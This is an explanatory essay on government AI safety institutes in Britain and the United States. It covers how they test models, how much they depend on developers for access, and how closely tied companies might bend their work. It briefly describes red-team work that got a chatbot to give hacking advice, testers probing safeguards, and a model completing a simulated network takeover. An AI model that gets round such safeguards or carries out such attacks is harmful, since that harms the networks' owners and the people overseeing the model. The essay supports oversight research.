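# Government AI safety institutes: the risks of close ties with AI companies and the limits of purely technical testing

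## What is a government AI safety institute, and how does it test a model?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. A model is the trained neural network inside a product such as ChatGPT. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, Japan set up a third in February 2024, and by the end of that year an international network linked ten such bodies. Most of their tests check whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, whether it could act on its own in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether the developer's safeguards hold against someone determined to get round them.

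### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the UK government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models. In November, at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). A New York Times report in The Indian Express traces the idea for the institute to a meeting earlier that year between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them, and argued that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

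Both original institutes have changed their names. AISI became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept its initials. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By autumn 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Most writing about it uses the name CAISI.

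*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together because they share three traits. They are part of government, they are technical, with researchers and engineers at their core, and they have no regulatory powers. The British institute sits in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the American one in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Japanese one in an agency of the economy ministry. The EU's AI Office also evaluates models, but it has regulatory powers, since it enforces the EU's AI Act.

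The institutes' lack of powers was deliberate. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator" and will not be responsible for decisions to release a model. If its staff find something alarming, they can tell the developer and ministers, but the developer decides what to do about the model. Araujo and colleagues see some advantage in this, because a body that neither fines nor licenses anyone can stay small and avoid political fights. They also think that belonging to a government has probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since a company that refuses to cooperate voluntarily risks a law that compels it to.

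### Money and staff

Published figures for the two budgets differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. UK AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. It also has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. The £360 million in the New York Times report of May 2026 is total government backing, enough for about five and a half years at the present rate. The newspaper's count of "roughly 100 employees" fits the technical staff alone. The £100 million in 2024 comparisons, such as CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, was the initial investment.

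The American centre is far smaller. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The think tank IFP counts about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which is spread over two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from a publication that covers AI policy, uses the same total and says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. At the New York Times's exchange rate, the British institute's £66 million is about $88 million, which is 5.9 times the $15 million total and nearly nine times the appropriation alone.

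IFP estimates that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year. A bill before Congress in July 2026 proposed $20 million, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. Much of the difficulty is pay. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of its researchers turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

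### One test, from agreement to publication

In autumn 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have long since overtaken it, but their technical report on the tests (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) is detailed enough for readers to follow the work from start to finish.

Anthropic gave both institutes access under voluntary agreements, for a limited period before it released the model to the public on 22 October 2024. The institutes received a pre-release version and warned that a later version might give different results. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation of the testing periods that companies have disclosed, cautions more generally that the version outside testers get may differ meaningfully from the one the public gets, and that access a week before launch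 does not necessarily mean a week of testing.

The institutes wanted to know how capable the model was in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development, and how well its safeguards worked. Each ran its own tests, and they compared results. In the first of four stages, staff ran trial versions on a "development set" of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for anything that had held the model back. They then adjusted the prompts and the software environment, ran the full set of evaluations, and finally reviewed the results and wrote them up. Testers who tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score will overestimate the model's abilities, so they need to keep the practice tasks separate from the scored ones.

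The American biology test shows how much a model's score can depend on the test's set-up. Staff used questions from LAB-Bench, a public collection of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, with a human baseline from PhD-level experts. Without outside tools, the model scored well below the experts in every category tested except reading tables from research papers. With software tools, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences, so testing it without tools would have understated its abilities. Evaluators call the effort to bring out everything a model can do "elicitation". The institutes expected real users, who would have more time, to find techniques that the institutes had missed.

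When a user could easily check whether an attempt had worked, the report uses "Pass@N", the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in N tries. This suits the study of misuse because an attacker can also try again. The error bars show one standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores across the tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. To halve the error, testers need four times as many tasks. The bars mainly show how the score might have changed if the testers had drawn a different sample of similar tasks. They don't show whether such tasks resemble what a real attacker would do.

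The institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the release. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, the company's document on the model, mentions the joint testing. The institutes published their technical report on 19 November, four weeks after the model came out. AISI chose not to publish its biology results. The report included a disclaimer that nobody should read the results as a sign that the model was safe to release.

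AISI still withholds some of its findings, which it says are sensitive, and shares them only with certain government agencies and companies. CAISI has published less since June 2026, when the administration stopped it from releasing its model assessments, as Transformer reported.

### Four ways of testing

The method that takes the fewest resources is the automated question set. Testers ask a model hundreds of questions. A second language model grades the open-ended answers against a marking scheme written by specialists, and the testers check those grades against the marks of human experts. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) says that question sets do not mirror real use and advises against drawing strong claims from them alone.

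In an agent task, the model takes actions to reach a goal instead of just answering questions. Software sends the model the goal, the tools available and a record of what has happened so far. The model proposes an action, and the software carries it out inside a sealed computer environment and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or runs out of time. Many of these tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden on a target computer, so scoring is automatic.

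*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which UK AISI published in April 2026, describes a harder test. AISI had built a simulated company network in which a full takeover takes 32 steps, and it estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps across its attempts, and the next best model averaged 16. But the network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but left open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

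In red teaming, people with relevant expertise try to get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent, or probe how much it could help with a harmful project. Testers may follow a scenario with fixed steps, or start from a broad goal and see how far they can get with the model's help. The work can be quick. According to the New York Times report, AISI's red team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But red teaming takes a lot of skilled labour, so it usually covers less than automated testing, and testers generally try each scenario only once.

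None of these methods measures whether a model makes a person more dangerous. To measure that, AISI runs what it calls human uplift studies, which UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* likens to randomised controlled trials. Participants, often novices, attempt a task with the help of an AI model, and the uplift is the difference between their performance and that of people using existing tools such as internet search. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so the tasks are harmless stand-ins, and the results are reliable only to the extent that these tasks resemble the dangerous ones. These studies are too slow to run for every danger or every model.

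In the autumn of 2024 AISI was piloting a system in which early results decided how much testing a model got. A light round of automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If it turned up something worrying, staff moved to a standard round with more manual work, which took another week or two. Large jumps in capability then led to an intensive round of several weeks, with full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The weakness of this system is that the light round can miss a problem and lead staff to skip the tests that would have found it, which AISI listed among its open questions. To save time, AISI also wrote its methods and draft reports before a model arrived, including the kind of headline statement it expected to make. This also helps by fixing the method before anyone has seen a result.

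AISI tested 16 models in its first year. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI, the American centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models still unreleased.

### What the developer hands over

How much any of these tests can reveal depends on the tester's access to the model. At the lowest level, the tester sends queries through the same kind of interface that customers use, with the safeguards switched on. If the model refuses a request, the tester learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not what the model could do if somebody got past them.

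AISI wants a "helpful only" version of a model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch off other safeguards and train the model further on chosen tasks. It calls this access essential for judging the full level of risk. NIST reports that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, and that its agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

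AISI also asks companies for internal information, including regular technical discussions with their testers and the results of their evaluations, which help it calibrate its own. Accounts differ on whether it also learns about training data and methods. UK AISI claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both can be true only if "approaches" means much less than the data and methods used in training.

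A company that logs an institute's queries could also learn what the test contains, so AISI seeks guarantees that developers will not keep such logs. Institutes and companies negotiate all of these terms, which have caused disputes in Britain.

### Model, system and deployment

An institute may have excellent access to a model and still know little about what happens when people use it. Three terms distinguish the things a test can examine, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can illustrate all three.

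The model is the trained network. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its benchmarks of challenging conversations on the network without system-level safeguards, to check its underlying behaviour.

The system is the product that a company builds around the network. In ChatGPT, OpenAI adds classifiers that make harmful help harder to get, limits on some content for teenagers, break reminders and parental controls. The same network also powers a set of always-on agents called dots, but that is a separate product, so a finding about one system may not apply to the other.

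Deployment is the use of that product by particular people in a particular setting. Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks ChatGPT about crash diets late at night, using an account that OpenAI's software has wrongly classified as an adult's. OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, but those rules would not apply here, even though the model and the system would be the same ones OpenAI had tested.

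Question sets and agent tasks mostly test the model, while red teaming often tests the system as well. Britain's founding plan for AISI went further and listed "societal impacts" among its four areas of evaluation, including psychological harm and effects on trust in institutions. AISI was to study some of these impacts after release, through usage data and incident reports. Testers cannot observe any of them directly in a test that lasts a few weeks and ends before launch.

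An institute that needs a developer's consent to get access to the developer's models and information may come to favour that company's commercial priorities. A narrow technical test may also make a system look safer than it is once real people and institutions use it.

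## How could close ties with developers change an institute's priorities?

Economists and political scientists use the term "regulatory capture" when an industry bends a public body to its own ends. The modern theory goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. In the classic example, established firms obtain a rule, such as an expensive licence requirement, that keeps new competitors out. Later researchers extended the idea to rules that are too weak and to officials who fail to enforce existing rules. AI safety institutes neither write nor enforce rules, so it isn't obvious that the theory covers them.

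### Can industry capture a body that does not regulate?

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say capture has occurred only if regulation, in its wording or in practice, repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests, and if the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. A decision that benefits a company isn't enough to show capture, because officials make mistakes and some policies that serve the public also suit a company. Carpenter and Moss accept that this strict definition will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are far more common.

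By this standard, someone who accuses an institute of serving AI companies has to say what the public interest requires of it, specifically enough for others to dispute. They then have to show that the institute's work shifted away from those requirements and towards what the companies wanted. Finally, they need evidence that the companies sought the shift and took action that plausibly caused much of it.

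In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of American AI policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture more loosely, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Successful lobbying for something that benefits the public therefore doesn't count. They also consider some industry involvement desirable, because companies know things about AI that officials need to learn.

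Both definitions concern regulation or policy, and an institute that only runs tests makes neither in the ordinary sense. But Wei and colleagues note that researchers have since developed broader models of capture that cover influence on various government bodies, and an AI safety institute is a government body.

The theory of regulatory capture gives a better reason to include the institutes. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models in which a government relies on an agency to watch a firm. The agency learns things about the firm that the government cannot see. When the information is damaging, the firm benefits from the agency's silence and will give up anything worth less than that benefit to secure it. To keep the agency honest, the government has to make reporting worth more to the agency than whatever the firm can offer. This applies even if the agency cannot fine or license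 anyone, as long as it knows something that the government or the public would act on. Institutes that test unreleased models often have such information.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off if the arrangement were abolished or entirely replaced. An institute that toned down its reports but still got dangerous flaws fixed would be a case of weak capture. One whose tests did little except help companies reassure the public when they launch products would be much closer to strong capture. Critics who find evidence of weak capture sometimes treat it as strong and conclude that the body should close.

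### What studies of AI companies' influence have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Their experts came mainly from American universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and Congress, with a few from Europe, and they approached nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These are the ones that came up most often:

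| Channel of influence | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and measures officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to admired executives and engineers | 7 |
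| Media capture | Influencing news coverage, for example through sponsored content | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They mostly feared weak rules or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, which was Stigler's original concern.

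The interviews also show why capture is hard to prove. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, interviewees named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview. If experts cannot agree on what the public interest is, they will struggle to agree that an agency has departed from it.

These numbers reflect the opinions of experts whom the researchers did not choose at random. The experts mainly discussed legislation, and the American institute was only a few months old, so the interviews contain little about testing bodies. The most relevant comment is a warning that private auditors of AI systems, who attend the same conferences as the companies they assess, may lack independence.

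In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, from lobbying to bribery, and searched for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a private discussion forum for researchers. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The team found 249 instances, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters ones. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

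These counts need careful reading. The researchers took the forum articles from a set they had collected because it dealt with capture. Two people read each article separately, and at first they picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles they had no mechanism in common, and they settled their differences by discussion. The list of mechanisms is also very broad. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the largest category was the evasion of existing laws on matters such as copyright and privacy. A company that ignores copyright law may do a lot of harm, but it has not captured a public body by doing so. Birhane and colleagues point out that their study does not measure how much capture there is or how it affects regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but the counts alone do not support that conclusion.

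Unlike both studies, Metcalf's philosophical paper *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) warns that powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that reproduces the paper's abstract, explains that AI safety rules are especially prone to this because the technology is complex, the stakes are high, and a few large firms hold most of the power. It says the likely harm is that the rules entrench the largest companies and shut out smaller developers.

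Even without powers of its own, an institute could contribute to rules that favour large developers. If it designs its tests around the practices of the three biggest developers, and a legislature later makes those tests compulsory, a small company might have to pay for procedures that fit somebody else's product. Capture could therefore make an institute demanding in ways that happen to suit the firms it knows best, as well as lenient towards them.

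None of this work directly measures influence on an AI safety institute, but it helps identify routes such influence could take. Five of these deserve separate treatment because they would distort different parts of an institute's work.

### The need for continued access

Private auditors usually depend on fees from the companies they audit. Governments fund the British and American institutes, which avoids this dependence, but the institutes still need the developers' consent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that outside evaluators need both access to a model and permission to assess it, and that assessments are more trustworthy when the assessor has no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. An institute that works under a negotiated agreement with a developer has at least a contractual tie.

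*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that evaluators who will want to test a company's next model may feel unspoken pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that would put their access at risk. A critical report can also set off a media backlash against the developer, which adds to the pressure. Auditors in other industries face similar pressures, but the law often requires their audits and sets the terms. The existence of this incentive does not show that evaluators have given in to it.

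An invented example shows how the incentive could affect people who care only about safety. Suppose access to one company's models lets an institute get 10 serious flaws fixed each year and would normally last 5 more years, making it worth 50 fixes. The institute has written a critical report on the company's latest model. Its staff think publishing the report would do as much good as 4 fixes, because other developers would learn from it and the company would come under pressure to improve. But the company might respond by ending the access, with probability *p*.

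If the institute publishes, it gains 4 fixes and loses 50*p* on average, so publishing leads to more fixes only if *p* is below 8%. Staff who put the risk at one in ten would expect to lose 5 fixes in order to gain 4, and they would withhold the report. They would do this without being bribed or threatened, because they want as many flaws fixed as possible.

The threshold of 8% is the value of the report divided by the value of the remaining access, so an institute that gets more flaws fixed has more reason not to publish. If it could get 20 flaws fixed a year instead of 10, it should publish only if the risk were below 4%. If the arrangement had only one year left, access would be worth 10 fixes and the threshold would rise to 40%. The pressure not to publish is strongest at the start of a long and productive relationship, when an institute is also forming its habits.

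However, the staff's calculation may have left out the loss of trust from withholding reports. Once outsiders suspect that an institute holds back critical reports, its favourable reports lose value too, because readers can't tell whether the testers found no problems or chose not to report them. If the institute counted that loss as equal to another 3 fixes, publishing would be worth 7, and the threshold would rise to 14%. Staff can easily overlook this loss because it builds up slowly, while an angry developer calls the next morning.

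There is also a good objection to the whole example. A company that shut out a government institute just after a critical report would look as if it had something to hide. It would also give its rivals an advantage and legislators an excellent argument for making access compulsory. If those consequences brought *p* down to 2%, the expected loss would be a single fix, and the institute should publish without much hesitation. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that escape human control, says developers trust the British institute enough to let it test models before release, a level of access that no other independent body has achieved. A company that withdrew from such an arrangement would find it awkward to explain why.

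But a company has milder options than ending access. It could deliver its next model a few days later than usual, offer fewer technical calls or leave some safeguards switched on during testing. Suppose this reduced the value of access by a fifth, or 10 fixes. The institute would then stay silent if it thought the company was more than 40% likely to respond this way. That threshold is much higher than 8%, but a mild response is also much more likely, because outsiders would probably never notice it and the company's reputation would hardly suffer.

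The example therefore depends on facts about particular companies and agreements, above all on how visible a reduction in access would be. It also shows that access dependence can change what an institute publishes without any capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The company in the example has done nothing, so an investigator who looked for threats or improper meetings would find none, even though the institute withheld its report.

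### Information that the company controls

An institute that is willing to publish may still have little to report if it doesn't know where to look for problems. The developer has watched the model throughout training, has run its own tests and can see how its staff use the model. The developer decides how much of this information to share with the institute.

When Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed information management, they mostly described companies withholding information. One expert pointed out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when companies normally released such information. Another described possible "stonewalling or slow-walking" of official inquiries. Companies can also release information selectively, for example by publicising responsible uses of their products to suggest that regulation is unnecessary. A former congressional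 staffer recalled a hearing at which a cryptocurrency firm's experts mixed helpful information with points that suited the firm. Listeners without that expertise find it difficult to tell the two apart.

Governments set up the institutes partly to close this gap, and direct testing closes some of it. To learn whether a model can break into a simulated network, testers can let it try instead of relying on what the company tells them. Direct testing works less well for facts that leave no clear trace in the model's answers. A tester cannot easily work out from a few weeks of queries what data went into a model, or what went wrong when the company's own engineers used it.

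Suppose a developer has noticed that its model starts ignoring instructions after many hours of continuous work. The developer gives the institute a week of access and doesn't mention the problem. The testers have many other things to check, so they run tasks that last an hour or two, find nothing unusual, and publish an honest report that is wrong about the most important point. Withheld information can distort an institute's findings in this way even when its staff are willing to criticize the company. These omissions tend to make models look safer than they are, because companies have more reason to hide bad news than good. The institute cannot correct for this by adding a margin of error, because it doesn't know how much it has missed.

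### Staff who move between companies and government

Testing advanced models requires skills that people mostly acquire at AI companies, which pay far more than a government can. Some people will therefore inevitably move between companies and institutes. This could affect an institute if its employees hope to work at a company later, or if people hired from companies bring a shared outlook with them.

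The evidence that this matters in AI policy is mixed. Experts identified the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry, in fewer than seven of the 17 interviews. Some said it was not yet a major issue, while others expected it to grow once AI rules were in force, because the officials who had written them would be so valuable to companies. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry. Birhane and colleagues found ten high-profile cases in the news articles they studied: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. These cases show that such moves happen, but not how often they changed a decision.

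Any distortion from close ties would be in how testers judge results. Two testers can disagree about whether the same result is alarming, and a person who spent years at a developer may have become used to behaviour that would shock a newcomer. Wei and colleagues group such effects under cultural capture, in which officials lean towards people they know, identify with or admire. Interviewees mentioned status as a source of this influence in seven interviews, but none thought that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way that some financial regulators had identified with banks.

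Career hopes can also work in the public's favour. Finding a serious flaw that the company's own team missed demonstrates a tester's skill and may lead to a job offer. The risk is greater for work that companies don't value. If researchers can build a career at a developer on hacking tests but not on studies of how chatbots affect lonely people, the institute may, over the years, find it much easier to recruit for the hacking tests, even if nobody softens a result.

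Some researchers gave up far higher pay to work at AISI, which is decent evidence that money wasn't their only concern when they joined. It is weaker evidence of how they will see things after five years, with the same companies still hiring.

### Agendas that follow what developers already measure

Agenda-setting came up in more of the interviews than anything else, and it is probably the kind of influence that applies best to the institutes. A new institute has to decide what to test. Developers already have published benchmarks, internal safety policies and lists of dangerous capabilities, and a small team under time pressure has good reasons to start with those. If the institute measures the same things as a company, it can compare their results and find mistakes in both, but it will also tend to share the company's view of which dangers matter.

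Several interviewees described how this works in policy debates. A company publishes its own safety policy, which becomes the starting point for discussing what the law should require. One expert complained that companies treat the diversity of people in generated images as the main ethical test of a system, although it covers only a small part of the problems. The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have more data and experts than anyone else. A British policy specialist said that once officials treat a political question as a technical discipline, groups without technical staff lose their say in it.

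In *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, writes that many of the British and American institutes' standards for validating safety came from industry or from joint work with it. Its example is Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to AI developers and announced a partnership with the American institute in February 2025.

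Such a partnership is weaker evidence of industry influence than AI Now suggests. A company can help write a strict test, and a standard developed without anyone who has practical experience might be useless. The institutes and developers may also worry about the same things because governments have their own reasons to fear cyberattacks and biological weapons, and feared them long before any AI company wrote a safety policy. Telling industry influence apart from an independent interest in national security would require finding questions that an institute planned to study but dropped after contact with developers, or dangers that worried its staff but that it never tested for.

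That evidence would be hard to collect, because close ties can change which risks an institute studies without making any individual test less accurate. A report on a model's hacking skills may be accurate in every detail even if the institute has neglected other risks.

### A ministry that also wants AI investment

The departments that house the British and American institutes exist largely to help businesses grow. The ministers who oversee an institute may therefore be negotiating with a developer over a new data centre while the institute's staff are looking for faults in that developer's model.

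Suppose testers find a serious flaw two weeks before a minister is due to announce an investment alongside the company's chief executive. Even if the minister doesn't order anyone to suppress the finding, the institute's director knows about the event and can decide to spend another month checking the report. Over time, the ministry can also influence the institute through its budget, its remit and the choice of its next director. These pressures would affect the institute's timing and resources, and whether anyone in government acts on a bad result.

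The research offers only indirect support for this channel. None of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought companies were trying to capture policy through the structure of government bodies. Birhane and colleagues have a category for governments that adopt the industry's view of an issue and play down other views. It appeared most often with arguments about economic competitiveness, in eight articles. But a government can agree with an industry without being influenced by it. For example, it may want AI investment because its voters want jobs. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, that would not be capture, although it could have the same effect on a safety report.

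Ministers also have reasons to protect an institute's work. A disaster involving a model that the government had welcomed would harm the minister and reduce public support for AI. Part of an institute's bargaining power also comes from the ministry, because developers want good relations with the people who decide on planning, electricity and taxes.

Much depends on whether the ministry is willing to use that power to support the institute. In the example of the critical report, *p* was low because a company that ended access would face public criticism and perhaps a new law. If the company expects ministers to stay quiet for the sake of an investment, it has less to fear, and *p* rises. The institute's staff can learn this from the news and will raise their own estimate of *p*.

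### Does the lack of powers make closeness safer?

Araujo and colleagues defend the institutes' close relations with industry. They accept that capture is a relevant concern that needs continued monitoring, but argue that an institute is better placed to work with companies if other agencies do the regulating. It can then concentrate on the science of testing and advise the regulators on what it finds. They also suggest that institutes prioritise transparency.

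This is a strong reason to worry less about the traditional form of capture. The regulators Stigler described could give companies something valuable, such as a licence or protection from competitors. An institute doesn't make the rules and can't grant exemptions from them, so a company has less to gain from winning it over. If an institute did become too friendly with companies, a separate regulator could still notice and take a harder line.

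Dividing the work between an institute that advises and a regulator that acts is a weaker answer to the problem of access, because the institute has no legal power to demand a model and so depends on the developer's goodwill. *Signals in the Noise* makes the related point that institutes cannot compel the access or the action that the most serious situations would require. The division also protects nobody unless the institute has a regulator to advise and that regulator has the authority to act on a bad test result.

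Araujo and colleagues also note that a single agency with both technical experts and regulatory powers might write sounder rules that better fit the industry's needs. They report the worry that a comfortable voluntary arrangement could weaken support for effective regulation. Legislators who hear that government experts already test the most advanced models may conclude that the risks are being dealt with.

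This worry is much older than AI. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the young federal railroad regulator. He wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while that supervision was almost entirely nominal. He expected the commission to become more sympathetic to the railroads over time. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted.

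Voluntary testing by the institutes might delay a law by reassuring people. It might also hasten one, because official reports of models breaking into computer networks give a legislature better grounds for acting than rumours do. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much an institute publishes and how plainly it writes. An institute that relies on companies for access to their models may publish less and write less plainly.

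A law giving institutes the right to demand models would not remove the danger by itself. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which examines proposals for licensed private bodies that would check AI systems, warns that legal mandates without sound institutional design can still leave oversight open to capture. A right to demand models would take away the developer's easiest way to retaliate, which is to withhold them. But the developer would still know more than the testers and pay better, and ministers would still want it to build data centres.

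## What does the British institute's record show?

If dependence on developers had shifted AISI towards their priorities, we would expect it to have asked for less, tested less or published less than the public interest required, in ways that suited the companies. Parts of its history look like this, but American security policy or the British government's own aims better explain other parts.

### A promise without details

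In June 2023 Rishi Sunak told a technology conference in London that the leading developers had promised Britain "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the government had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the promise meant. It could have meant a copy of each model on secure government computers, or access to the models on the companies' own machines, where the companies could watch the tests.

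The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, alter it and study its inner workings. The companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft, and giving them to one government would make it harder to refuse the next. Officials then realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded it had been a mistake. TIME reports that they thought it far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them and risk losing access.

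This is the most direct evidence of access dependence in AISI's history, because officials gave it as a reason. It is weaker evidence of damage, because the companies had a real security concern and their refusal did not stop the tests that the government had planned. The refusal did limit what AISI could conclude from those tests. In January 2025 Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that evaluations could not confidently rule out all risks, and that some of the experiments that would give more confidence were possible only inside the companies, at least with the access AISI then had. Besides being refused the weights, AISI lacked the expertise and computers to examine them. Irving said AISI would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

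AISI got more of what it wanted on keeping its tests secret. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests on their servers and not to make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models.

Early access took longer to arrive. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the developers had not given AISI the access that Sunak had announced. By January 2025 TIME had named three leading models that AISI tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google released Gemini Ultra in early 2024, so one company had already cooperated by the time of Politico's report. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed in June and o1 later that year.

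Commercial interest best explains these first 18 months. The companies had property to protect and no legal duty to hand anything over. Ministers made refusal easier by announcing a commitment so vague that no one could tell when a company had broken it.

Government researchers later got much deeper access. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given them internal security information and access to its systems at several stages of development, in versions the public never gets. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the testers tried to get round early safeguards and that Anthropic changed its defences in response to what they found. This account comes from Anthropic, which benefits from looking cooperative. Still, it describes the kind of result that TIME had found missing eight months earlier, when AISI had yet to prove that its testing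 made AI systems safer.

TIME also found that AISI often didn't publish its results or say whether a company had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Withholding instructions for an attack protects the public, and withholding trade secrets mainly protects the company, but an outsider can't tell which reason explains a missing result. Irving acknowledged to TIME that "we want to preserve our relationships with labs" and said this is hard to avoid when everything is voluntary.

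### From safety to security

In November 2023 the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave AISI the task of exploring "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of human control over AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The release does not mention misinformation, but the institute will find misinformation difficult to study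 because it has to keep away from freedom of speech.

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the announcement, unless AISI was already doing little work on bias. In his speech at the Munich Security Conference, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle*, he defended the change by saying that AISI's staff are scientists, not politicians, and should not decide what counts as bias or discrimination. This is a fair argument against having AISI set the standard but a weaker one against measuring bias at all, since a scientist can report how differently a model treats two groups and leave others to decide whether the difference is acceptable.

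The press release gives some support to the idea that commercial aims shaped the change. According to the press release, the renamed institute would boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy. The same document announced an agreement with Anthropic on "AI opportunities". Poor test results are awkward for a body that is supposed to increase confidence in the product it tests.

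But developers did not obviously gain from the new remit. Biological weapons and loss of control are among the risks most likely to persuade a legislature to restrict a model. Developers already measure these risks, so the change brought AISI's agenda closer to theirs, but there is no sign that they asked for it. The criminal misuse team looks more like a priority of the Home Office than of any company. American influence is plausible, since the new US administration disliked work on bias, and Kyle spoke only days after Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. But nobody has shown that the administration asked for the change. British policy explains it best, because the government wanted economic growth and had made national security a founding principle of its approach to AI.

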